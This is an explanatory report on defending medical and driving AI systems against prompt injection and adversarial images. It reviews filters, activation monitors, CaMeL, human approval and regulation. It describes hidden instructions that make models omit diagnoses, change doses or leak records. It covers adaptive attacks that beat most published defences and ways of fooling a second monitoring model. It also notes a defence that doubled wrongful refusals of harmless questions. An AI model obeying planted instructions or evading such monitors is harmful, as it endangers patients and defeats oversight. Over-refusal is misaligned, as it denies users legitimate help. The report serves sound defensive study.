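*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines detection, purification and prompt correction for driving VLMs. A network rebuilds the camera image block by block and measures the error in each block. Errors concentrated in one area suggest a patch, which the software covers with a grey mask. If the errors are spread across the image, which suggests faint noise, the software makes three rounds of adjustment, looking for words that match the image better and adding them to the prompt.

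The main test used Dolphins, the open driving model from the patch experiments. Each score in the table is an average of the answers' accuracy score, their wording score and a grade from a GPT model, across six kinds of question about the road. The attack added noise to the whole image.

| Defence | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.03 | 40.86 |
| JPEG compression | 43.20 | 39.25 |
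| Smoothing by total variation | 38.15 | 34.20 |
| Rebuilding by a neural network (NRP) | 45.55 | 40.75 |
| NutVLM | 46.83 | 41.74 |

The strongest noise attack lowered the model's score by four points, and NutVLM recovered less than one of them. The simpler cleaning methods made the model worse with or without an attack. NutVLM did better against patches, raising the score under the strongest attack from 50.86 to 53.64, as graded only by GPT. The paper's headline improvement of 4.89% is the sum of the average gains against noise (1.06) and patches (3.83), which makes little sense because the gains come from separate tests with different scoring.

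The averages also hide a safety problem, since under the strongest noise attack the score on questions about traffic lights was lower with NutVLM (54.77) than without it (59.03). The detector correctly classified only 71.9% of driving inputs as clean, patched or noisy, with an F1 score of 73.9%.

Prompt correction slowed the system from 0.46 to 0.44 frames a second, adding about a tenth of a second per frame. The published comparison doesn't isolate the detector's delay. At either speed, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 30 metres between answers, so both versions are too slow to steer a moving car.

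Peng and colleagues describe their main attack as adaptive, but its designers adapted it to driving models, not to NutVLM, which came later. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for a patch that the network reconstructs well. A readable sign might also pass as an ordinary part of the road.

### Guardrails for medical models

In *MPIB*, Lee and colleagues tested four defences on all 13 models. The first told the model to give the system prompt priority over retrieved documents. The second used a small model to rewrite the question and remove planted instructions, the third did the same to retrieved documents, and the fourth did both. The table shows severe harm when the instruction was planted in the question or in a document, and the share of harmless questions that the model refused.

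| Defence | Qwen 2.5 72B: question | Document | Refused | Meditron 70B: question | Document | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 7.8% | 3.1% | 94.0% | 53.1% | 16.0% |
| Ranking instruction | 67.2% | 1.6% | 3.4% | 98.5% | 48.4% | 33.3% |
| Rewritten question | 50.7% | 4.7% | 3.0% | 89.6% | 45.3% | 17.0% |
| Rewritten document | 65.7% | 6.2% | 3.1% | 94.0% | 42.2% | 16.0% |
| Both rewritten | 56.7% | 4.7% | 3.8% | 98.5% | 37.5% | 33.6% |

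No combination of model and defence brought the rate of severe harm from planted questions below 50.7%. For Meditron, an open medical model, rewriting both texts reduced harm from documents but doubled wrongful refusals. Qwen's drop from 7.8% to 1.6% could be chance, since it represents a change from five answers to one out of 64. Lee and colleagues describe the rewriting defences as diagnostic tools that are unfit as production guardrails.

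Hauke and colleagues obtained better results by monitoring Gemma's internal state. After the model writes an answer, software records the numbers in one of its middle layers for each token. A second model, the verbaliser, turns these numbers into short descriptions, and a third model judges whether the descriptions suggest manipulation. The judge never sees the original letter, so the planted text can't reach it directly. The researchers tested two attacks on 50 real discharge letters, one meant to make Gemma omit the patient's diagnoses and the other to make it promote a particular drug. They planted each instruction either as a style guide or as a forged system instruction.

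| Attack | Caught from internal state | Caught from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omission, style guide | 49 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Omission, forged instruction | 45 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Drug promotion, style guide | 39 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Drug promotion, forged instruction | 7 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The omission results matter for the discharge assistant because an output filter has little to detect when the harm comes from what an answer leaves out. Two physicians who read a sample of the answers also flagged almost none of the omissions. But the monitor usually missed the most effective attack, the forged instruction that promoted a drug every time. On Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged that attack in 6 of 50 letters, the same number as among clean letters.

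On Gemma, the monitor wrongly flagged one of 50 clean letters in each task. With so few letters, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 11%, which would mean 1,100 false alarms a day on 10,000 harmless requests. The monitor doesn't alter the model's answers, so accuracy on clean letters stays the same unless the hospital blocks what the monitor flags. Hauke and colleagues don't report the delay in seconds, but the system runs the model a second time and generates a description for every token of the answer. It would therefore suit a summary that a physician reads later better than a live conversation. It also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which a hospital has with an open model but usually not with a commercial one.

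Of the medical defences above, this monitor has the best evidence for catching omissions. However, its judge's instructions listed the types of attack in the test, and nobody has yet tried to design an attack that evades the monitor.

### When the attacker adapts

An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) built such attacks against 12 published defences. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The team's programs repeatedly proposed attack texts, scored the results and revised the best ones. The team also ran a contest in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences by hand.

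| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat trusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Train the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a classifier | Over 90% |
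| PIGuard | Filters text with a classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the model | 95% |

On the same set of tasks, MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% success rate for a fixed list of attacks. Testing against a fixed list overstates protection because the list contains texts that worked on earlier, often undefended models. The defence's designers may have trained on those texts or similar ones, so blocking them shows only that the defence recognises old attacks. An attacker can discard failed texts and keep looking. Many of the successful texts resembled ordinary office notes, and a filter strict enough to block them would also block many harmless documents.

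Nasr and colleagues gave their attack programs large computing budgets and, in tests against filters, showed them the detector's confidence score after each try. Someone who posts a letter to a hospital gets no such feedback, but could download a public filter and practise on it first. The human contestants succeeded with only limited feedback. On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants as a group succeeded on every task. The search also beat MELON 76% of the time without using any knowledge of how MELON worked.

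### Combining filters, and what they still achieve

A hospital might hope to make up for weak filters by using several. Suppose each of three filters misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If three filters each miss 10% of attacks, 0.1% get through when their failures are independent, but 10% get through when all three miss the same attacks. Real filters probably fall between these extremes. For example, if 5% of attacks fool all three filters and the other failures are independent, about 5% get through, which is 50 times the rate under full independence. Filters trained on similar examples are likely to miss some of the same attacks, and Nasr and colleagues' attacks still worked against several filters combined. Combining filters also increases false alarms. Three filters that each wrongly stop 1%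 of harmless requests would together stop 297 of 10,000 a day if their mistakes were independent.

Nasr and colleagues nevertheless consider filters useful against crude and opportunistic attacks. If the attacker sends 50 letters, each with a 2% chance of success, a filter that misses 10% of such letters cuts the chance that at least one succeeds from 64% to 9.5%. It would also flag about 45 letters, which gives staff a good opportunity to notice the attack and block the sender. If the attacker has first found a wording that the filter accepts, the chance returns to 64% and the filter flags none of the letters.

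A filter is worth having if its false alarms are tolerable, but a hospital or carmaker that adds one should keep its other restrictions on the model's actions. If an attacker has time to practise, the threat rating should use the filter's success rate against adaptive attacks.

### Injection rates for 2026 models

Newer models resist a single injection attempt much better than the models in the early medical studies, but attacks succeed more often when attackers can try repeatedly. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had three leading language models attack three others, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in 21 scenarios. The attacking model could see each response and change its approach, while the defending model treated every message as a new conversation.

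| | First attempt | Up to 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All defending models | 0–1% | 8.3–19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Within that range | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Within that range | 11.1% |

If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, 15 attempts would have a 14% chance of at least one success. Repetition alone could therefore explain much of the rise, so the result doesn't show how much the attackers gained by adapting. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with a single attacker can miss many weaknesses.

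The average rates are also a poor guide to how a model will do on any one task. Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower overall rate of successful attacks than GPT-5.4, but in one scenario attacks succeeded against Claude 60% of the time and against GPT-5.4 only 7% of the time. The scenarios were not specific to hospitals or cars, so a hospital choosing between two models would need to test them on its own documents.

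Developers publish the results of their own prompt injection tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Readers should check how many attempts each test allowed and whether the developer's own filters were on. An attack with a 1% success rate per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, whereas a 1% success rate over 100 attempts implies about 0.01% per attempt. A hospital that runs the model through another company's product may not have the developer's filters.

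## Limiting what a manipulated model can do

Filters and training make attacks fail more often, but an attacker with time to practise may still get through, so the rest of the system has to limit the damage. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once a tool-using assistant has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. A hospital can enforce much of this rule with ordinary software, but a carmaker can't apply it directly because a driving model has to act on whatever appears in front of its cameras.

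### Fewer tools and one patient at a time

Least privilege means giving a system only the data and actions that its task requires. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues advised developers not to let generative models take high-sensitivity actions until better defences existed. Hospital record systems can instead permit some actions and block others. In *PhysicianBench*, as in many commercial record systems, a model uses one type of request to read a record and another to create an order, so a server can accept the first and refuse the second. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), another test of models connected to patient records, provides nine tools that read the record and three that write to it. A discharge assistant could have only the reading tools it needs and one tool that saves a draft.

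Every call to those tools must include a patient's number. If the model supplies the number, a planted instruction could make it supply another patient's. The hospital's software should instead take the number from the chart the physician has open, and the server should refuse requests about any other patient. A request for every patient with HIV could then reveal one patient at most. In a car, tying access to the current user would stop a passenger from opening the owner's messages.

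Rules written into the prompt are a weaker control. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) ran 374,000 trials with five models on fictional patient records, counting how often a model looked up a patient's identity for a clinical question that didn't require it. Three models made such lookups in 13.8% to 96.9% of trials under the loosest rules and 1.3% to 6.7% under the strictest. Claude Opus 4.8 never did, but under one set of rules it skipped 15.4% of the lookups that other tasks required. Even under the strictest rules, about half or more of the three models' unnecessary lookups left no identifier in the answer, so a hospital has to audit the tool calls as well as the answers.

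The researchers then added a gate that judged each lookup DeepSeek V4 Pro proposed and could block it before it ran. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, the gate stopped all 1,356 unnecessary lookups and blocked 0.6% of 3,832 necessary ones. This is a best case, because the judge received the same definition of "necessary" that the researchers used for scoring. The pressure to look up identities came from the user's request, and the study didn't test planted text.

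A planted instruction can leak a record only if the assistant can see private data, reads text from an attacker and has a way to send data out. A discharge assistant needs the patient's record and letters from outside the hospital, so the hospital should remove the third condition by blocking email, as well as web links and images in the assistant's answers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an image's web address can carry stolen data to an attacker as soon as the chat window loads the image.

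Two models can split a task that requires both reading and sending. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, replayed 649 injections that had all worked on a single agent. Only two succeeded when one agent read the messages and another, which never saw the original text, took the actions. None succeeded when the reading agent also had to use a fixed output format. Cheng and Tsao work for a security company, and they did not adapt the attacks to the new design.

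### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, takes this division further by fixing the plan before any model reads untrusted text. In a discharge assistant it would work like this:

1. A planning model receives the physician's request and descriptions of the tools. It never sees the letters or notes.
2. It writes a short program that fetches the medication list and the referral letter, extracts any recommended drug and dose, drafts a summary and saves a proposed medication change.
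3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores each result under a name that the program can use, without showing the content to the planning model.
4. When the program has to make sense of some text, the interpreter passes it to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return an answer.
5. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from that value inherits the tags.
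6. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the hospital's policies. For example, a policy could require approval for any dose that came from an outside letter.

Text hidden in the letter can make the quarantined model give a wrong answer, but it can't add a step to the program. The tags are needed because the program's existing steps can also do harm. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example without tags in which the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply that the program was going to send anyway.

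### What CaMeL costs

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report that a model completed 77% of the office, banking and travel tasks in AgentDojo with CaMeL and 84% without it. The model also used about 2.8 times as many tokens with CaMeL.

Later tests found larger drops in performance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran teams of agents on industrial maintenance tasks. Putting each agent under CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The drop may be larger for assistants that click through screens. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to such assistants and kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance.

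CaMeL does worst when the next step depends on what the assistant finds. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks of this kind, such as a purchase in which the checkout page requires a login first. CaMeL completed none of them with any of four models, whereas GPT-4o without a defence completed 53%. No attack succeeded against CaMeL either, but this is weak evidence of security because the assistant also completed no tasks. CaMeL did better on AgentDojo, partly because only 6 of that benchmark's 97 tasks require this kind of replanning, by Li and colleagues' count. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL also needs extensive policies for each set of tasks, which a hospital would have to write and maintain.

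A fixed plan should suit a routine discharge, which follows much the same steps each time, better than a diagnostic work-up, in which one test result determines the next test. A hospital can measure the loss in performance by running past discharges with and without CaMeL.

More flexible designs give up some certainty. *Twin Agent* (2026) has one agent explore the untrusted material and send short hints to a second agent that acts, but it offers no formal guarantee. Progent checks each tool call against a list of permissions. In a small test by Narisetty and colleagues, it cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2% but also cut task completion from 45% to 27%. An attack written to beat Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time, but the team tried just one such attack, on a small model, and works for a company that builds agent security tools.

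### What CaMeL cannot protect

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. Two agents under CaMeL handled the text as data, but one put a summary of it into a request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The same failure could occur when a discharge assistant writes requests to a pharmacy agent. The researchers propose sending instructions and data separately, and no attack in their main test succeeded when they did this. But the test used a fixed list of attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL.

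The tags can also fail to record an attacker's influence. Suppose the program sets a dose of 5 mg but changes it to 10 mg if the letter reports normal kidney function. Both numbers come from the trusted program, but whoever wrote the letter decides which one applies. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter does not always track such dependencies.

Narisetty and colleagues point out that CaMeL is not designed to prevent misleading text. A false summary can harm a patient even if the model makes no forbidden tool call. They also consider tasks in which untrusted text has to drive an action the deepest open problem for these defences. Such tasks are common in clinical work, since a specialist's letter often should change a patient's medicines. The usual solution is to ask a person to approve the change.

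### The four-layer clinical workflow

In October 2026, Goh and colleagues proposed a workflow that combines human approval with three automatic layers. The last column of the table shows the workflow applied to an instruction hidden in a referral letter.

| Layer | What it does | Effect on the hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Verifies the user and limits the number of requests | None, because the physician's login is genuine |
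| Input validation | Screens prompts and outside documents for known attack patterns | Stops familiar wordings |
| Output governance | Checks each tool call against the permitted actions | Stops actions outside the assistant's task |
| Human review | Asks a person to approve high-impact actions, such as changing a record | Stops a bad change if the reviewer notices it |

Approved actions and ordinary answers then pass through a final content filter. A summary shown on screen involves no tool call, so it skips the previous two layers and goes through only this filter. Saving the summary to the record would require approval, but the physician may already have relied on it. A hospital could close this gap by treating every discharge summary as a high-impact action.

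Goh and colleagues present the workflow as a concept that still needs testing in real health services. Until then, nobody knows how many attacks the four layers would together stop, or how much work they would add.

### Controls outside the driving model

A carmaker can keep the voice assistant away from steering and brakes with a gateway, a small computer that passes only listed messages between the car's networks. The list might include a new destination or a cabin temperature between 16 and 28 degrees, but no brake commands. The gateway's own software also needs protection. In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek gained control of a Jeep's brakes through its entertainment system by rewriting the software on a chip that linked that system to the network controlling the brakes. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Even a secure gateway would pass on a permitted destination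 that the driver didn't want.

The driving model has to control the steering, so a separate program should check each path before the car follows it. An independent collision check compares the path with the positions of obstacles and brakes if the car is about to run out of room to stop. The distance it needs is:

distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and hard braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road, the distances are:

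| Speed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 7 m |
| 50 km/h | 16 m |
| 80 km/h | 38 m |
| 100 km/h | 57 m |

A speed limit enforced outside the model makes the collision check more effective. Suppose a false roadside board sends a car into a closed lane and the check detects a worker 10 metres ahead. A car travelling at 30 km/h stops in time, but one travelling at 50 km/h is still moving at about 36 km/h when it hits the worker.

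Limits on steering help less. If software caps sideways acceleration at 3 m/s², the car can still move half a lane (1.75 metres) in 1.1 seconds. A cap of 1 m/s² increases this to 1.9 seconds, which gives other safeguards a little more time to act but could also prevent the car from swerving around a child.

If the checks keep rejecting the model's paths, a simpler program should bring the car to a safe stop. This program needs its own computer and power supply so that it still works when the main computer fails. But anyone who can make the checks reject good paths can use it to stop cars on a motorway, so the carmaker should count false stops as well as prevented collisions.

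### When the monitor shares the model's cameras

These controls protect the car only if the attack on the model doesn't also affect them.

| Control | With its own sensors | With the model's cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Collision check | Can detect a worker whom a patch hides from the model | May miss the same worker |
| Speed limit | Holds if it comes from a trusted map and the wheel sensors | A false speed sign can raise it |
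| Steering limit | Holds if it comes from motion sensors | Can fail if it depends on lane markings in the image |
| Sensor cross-check | Shows when cameras and lidar disagree | Can find agreement between two readings of one altered image |
| Safe stop | Can find a clear place to stop | May stop the car in the wrong place |

A detector that only outlines obstacles can't follow written directions, so even if it shares the driving model's cameras, it may still find the worker when a readable sign has misled the model. It is much less likely to help against a patch, because the patches in the driving experiments often worked on models they weren't designed for. An attacker who alters the camera feed itself affects every program that uses it.

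Foerster and colleagues found a similar weakness in assistants that operate computers. They used a second model to check the first one's reading of the screen, then altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the first model's wrong answer looked plausible to the second. A carmaker should test for the same failure if its monitor and driving model use the same images, although this work isn't evidence about vehicles.

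The attacks on TransFuser suggest that lidar or radar should help more in a separate program than as another input to the driving model. These sensors have blind spots too. For example, many car radars filter out stationary objects to avoid false alarms.

### How much human approval adds

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have reason to doubt it, which researchers call automation bias. In the experiment with hidden hostile instructions, physicians accepted many harmful suggestions and seldom suspected manipulation. Human approval is therefore a weak control when the reviewer relies on the same model for the facts.

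Frequent warnings cause alert fatigue. In a 2006 review of conventional prescribing software, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were probably unimportant, but a clinician who routinely dismisses alerts may also dismiss an important one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers can approve unsafe actions.

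Hospital staff can review an assistant's actions more carefully if they only have to approve the ones that change the patient record. Suppose a ward discharges 30 patients a day and the assistant makes 12 tool calls for each. Reviewing all 360 calls at ten seconds each would take an hour. If only two calls per patient change the record, staff could spend a minute on each of those in the same time. For a dose change, the approval screen should show the old dose, the new dose and the relevant passage of the original letter. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should retrieve all three, because a manipulated model could write a convincing explanation for a bad change.

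A surgeon may have only seconds and no free hand to open another record, but can usually look at the tissue directly. A false reading of "no bleeding" is most dangerous for an area the surgeon isn't watching. Hospitals should therefore be wary of relying on a model alone to monitor part of an operation.

Drivers have even less opportunity to intervene. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car starts to stop on its own. At 50 km/h, a car covers 139 metres in that time. A manipulated model may not trigger a request, since its output can look normal. Asking the driver for approval is suitable for a change of destination but too slow to protect a worker 10 metres ahead.

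### From a referral letter to a medication change

Suppose an attacker sends a letter from a referring clinic's hijacked mailbox, the route with the highest risk value in the threat rating. The letter contains hidden instructions for the assistant to double the patient's dose of a blood thinner, leave out a penicillin allergy and email the record to an outside address. The hospital uses CaMeL and the other controls above.

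The physician opens the patient's chart and asks for a discharge summary and any medication changes. The login is genuine, and the input filter misses the text hidden in the letter because the attacker tested it on a similar filter. The planning model writes its program without reading the letter. The quarantined model then reads the letter and follows the hidden instructions, returning a doubled dose and a summary that omits the patient's allergy.

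| What the attacker wants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Email the record | Nothing leaves, because the program has no such step and the assistant has no email tool |
| Double the dose | The interpreter stops the automatic change and asks the physician |
| Hide the allergy | Ordinary software copies the allergy list from the record into the summary |
| Misreport the clinic's advice | The false statement reaches the physician |

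The dose gets further than the email because the program already includes a step for saving medication changes. The interpreter stops it at that step because its tag shows that it came from an outside letter. The outcome then depends on the physician, who sees the old and new doses beside a passage that appears to come from a genuine clinic. A check on dose limits would probably catch a tenfold increase, but a doubled dose may still be within the normal range. If the change seems plausible, the physician can phone the clinic on a number from the hospital's own directory, since the attacker could have altered the number in the letter.

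The misleading summary is harder to stop. If it omits the original letter's recommendation for a blood test in three days, the physician would have to read the letter to find it, because the hospital has no other copy of that advice. The hospital can require physicians to read the original whenever an outside letter affects treatment. It can also link each statement in the summary to its source, but links won't reveal an omission.

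If the physician approves the summary, the software should save the tags with it, so that the tags still mark the outside text when an assistant retrieves the summary at the patient's next admission.

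## Meeting security rules and handling incidents after release

A company that has limited what a manipulated model can do must still prove this to a regulator or buyer, and prove it again when the system changes. The required evidence depends on whether the product is legally a medical device, ordinary software or part of a vehicle.

### Medical devices in the United States

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers *cyber devices*, which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) counts a device with, for example, a USB port as able to connect, even if its maker never intended it to. FDA reissued this guidance in February 2026 to match a new quality-management regulation (RAPS, *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance*).

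A manufacturer applying to sell a cyber device must give FDA:

- a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release, including those that outside researchers report
- evidence of processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
- a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components

The manufacturer also has to supply patches on a regular, justified cycle, and as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risk.

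These duties are legal requirements, but most of the guidance is advice on how to meet them. FDA recommends submitting penetration test reports that state who did the testing, how independent they were of the developers, how long they tested and what they found. It also suggests repeating security tests after release, for example once a year. In one of its examples, nursing-station software lacks encryption against a recently identified threat. FDA would probably find the software not equivalent to the device already on sale, so it could not reach the market by the usual route.

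If a manufacturer leaves a risk for users to manage, FDA wants the manufacturer to consider testing whether users can manage it. For a model that drafts imaging reports, that would mean measuring how often radiologists catch an error planted in a draft.

### Clinical assistants outside the device rules

Since 2016, US law has excluded decision-support software from the definition of a device if it passes four tests. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) gives the first of these tests, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the last two.

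1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

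A vision-language model that reads scans or surgical video fails the first test, and a chatbot that recommends treatment directly to patients fails the third. A discharge assistant that reads only text and shows the physician its sources could pass all four. The same law separately excludes administrative software and electronic patient records, and those exclusions may cover a tool that only drafts notes.

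FDA loosened its reading of these tests in January 2026. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option when only one is clinically appropriate. Arnold & Porter note that FDA hasn't defined "clinically appropriate". According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, software that predicts future cardiovascular risk from established clinical data can stay outside the rules, but becomes a device if it predicts an imminent event or uses unvalidated inputs. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, add that FDA issued the change without public comment and that the text doesn't specifically mention AI.

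The fourth test protects only weakly against manipulation because it depends on the software's intended purpose, not on how physicians respond to its advice. In the experiment with hostile hidden instructions, physicians often accepted harmful advice. A planted instruction can also remove the fact a physician needs to judge a recommendation. FDA does not review the security of an excluded assistant before sale, so a hospital has to demand comparable security evidence in its contract.

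### Health privacy law

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to hospitals and their vendors whether or not a product is a medical device. Its Security Rule requires them to analyse risks to electronic patient data, control access and record activity in their systems, but it does not require them to test for prompt injection.

The US health department, HHS, proposed a stricter HIPAA Security Rule in January 2025. MeriTalk's *HHS Moves to Boost HIPAA Cybersecurity Protections* lists the main additions, including multi-factor authentication, encryption, separated networks, vulnerability scans every six months, and a penetration test and compliance audit every year. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that HHS has moved its projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security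 Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) explains that the new date is a planning estimate and that the existing rule still applies.

HHS finalized another HIPAA rule in November 2026. It changes the Privacy Rule, for example by cutting the time to answer a patient's request for records from 30 days to 15, according to National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy*. Some descriptions wrongly call the new rule a security update. Most of its requirements apply from 19 July 2027.

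Hospitals will also have to amend many vendor contracts in writing by 18 January 2028 at the latest, as National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI* describes. They could use the negotiations to require advance notice of model changes.

### European device law and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has no general exclusion for software whose reasoning a clinician can review, so an assistant that falls outside US device rules may be a device in Europe. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent assessor called a notified body must examine it. The manufacturer must develop the software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and protect it against unauthorised access.

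The EU AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, including logs, human oversight and resistance to attack. Article 15 lists data poisoning, model poisoning, attacks on confidentiality and inputs designed to make a model err, a category broad enough to include a hidden instruction in a letter.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these requirements:

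| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where equivalent product rules can replace AI Act requirements |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for listed stand-alone uses, which include emergency patient triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in medical devices that need third-party assessment |
| No date set | Vehicle law takes in matching requirements |

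Medical devices will have to meet both laws unless the EU changes the rules. A pending revision of the MDR would make device rules the main framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

The AI Act treats vehicles differently because it lists vehicle approval law in Section B of Annex I. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to high-risk AI in Section B products, mostly those on classification, real-world testing and changes to other laws. The EU intends to write corresponding requirements into vehicle law later. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists vehicles among the products with a 2028 deadline, but this doesn't match the amended Article 2(2).

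### Vehicles

Carmakers must meet UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity to sell in the EU, Japan and other places that apply UN vehicle rules. An approval authority first certifies the company's cybersecurity management system for up to three years. The carmaker then has to show that it has assessed the risks for each vehicle type, put protections in place and tested them. Most carmakers assess the risks using the ISO/SAE 21434 method. The regulation lists threats, but the carmaker must also consider any other relevant risk, such as a printed sign that misleads a driving model.

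After approval, the carmaker has to monitor for attacks, respond to them and keep enough data for forensic analysis. The EU has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024. In the US, carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards instead of going through this approval system.

UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to have a certified process for software updates. They must determine whether an update affects the vehicle's approval, check that it is compatible with each car, and protect it from tampering. If an update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

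ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles, from training data to monitoring in use. This voluntary specification mainly concerns errors and shortcomings in AI components, so following it does not show that a model resists attack.

### The assurance file

An assurance file sets out the argument that a system is secure enough to use. It should contain a claim someone could disprove, the evidence, the assumptions behind it and the remaining risk. A manufacturer can draw on the same file for FDA, a notified body or a vehicle authority. A hospital buying an excluded assistant can ask the vendor for one. Here is an invented example for a discharge assistant:

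| Part | Weak version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant blocks 99% of prompt injections | In release 4.2, text hidden in an outside letter cannot send data out or change a prescription without approval. It makes the summary omit the letter's follow-up advice in at most 1% of attempts |
| Evidence | The vendor ran a public list of attacks | The server refused every forbidden tool call. In 300 independent trials with attacks refined against this release, no summary omitted the advice |
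| Assumptions | None stated | The attacker cannot see the summaries, and nobody has changed the model, prompt or filters |
| Remaining risk | Low | Fifty letters could have up to a 39% chance of causing at least one omission, which the physician may miss |

The weak claim doesn't define success or specify the model version, and its evidence comes from old attacks that a filter may simply recognise. The repaired claim separates what ordinary software enforces from what the model does only most of the time. It also makes the product look less safe, which is useful because a hospital that can't accept a 39% risk may require physicians to read every outside letter themselves.

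Someone should be responsible for checking each assumption after release. If the vendor changes the model, for example, the evidence no longer supports the 1% figure until the tests are repeated.

### Logs and monitoring

The FDA recommends that devices log security events and store the logs off the device. Its examples include login attempts, configuration changes and unusual network traffic, none of which would reveal a planted sentence in a referral letter. A hospital also needs to record the identity and version of every document the model read; the versions of the model, system prompt and filters; the tool calls; the output; and the name of whoever approved it. It should save the output because a model that chooses tokens partly at random may write something different when an investigator repeats the request.

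A car can keep the last minute of data in memory and save it after a crash, hard braking or a rejected path. The saved data should include the planned path and the results of the independent checks. Compressed video takes less space, but compression can remove the faint pixel changes an attacker made, so the car should also save a few frames exactly as the model received them.

Monitoring can detect a general decline in a model's performance. Suppose clinicians check 200 summaries a month and normally find a serious omission in six of them (3%). If the hospital investigates whenever they find 12 or more, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 2% of months, or roughly once every four years. If the true rate doubles to 6%, the check has a slightly better than even chance of triggering an investigation each month. It would almost certainly miss an attack on a single patient, so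 the hospital also needs alerts for individual events, such as a blocked attempt to open another patient's record.

### When the vendor changes the model

A hospital should use a fixed model version where the vendor offers one, and require notice before that version changes. It can then test the old and new versions on the same cases, with and without attacks. Testers have to refine the attack texts again for the new model, because texts that worked on the old one may fail for reasons that have little to do with security.

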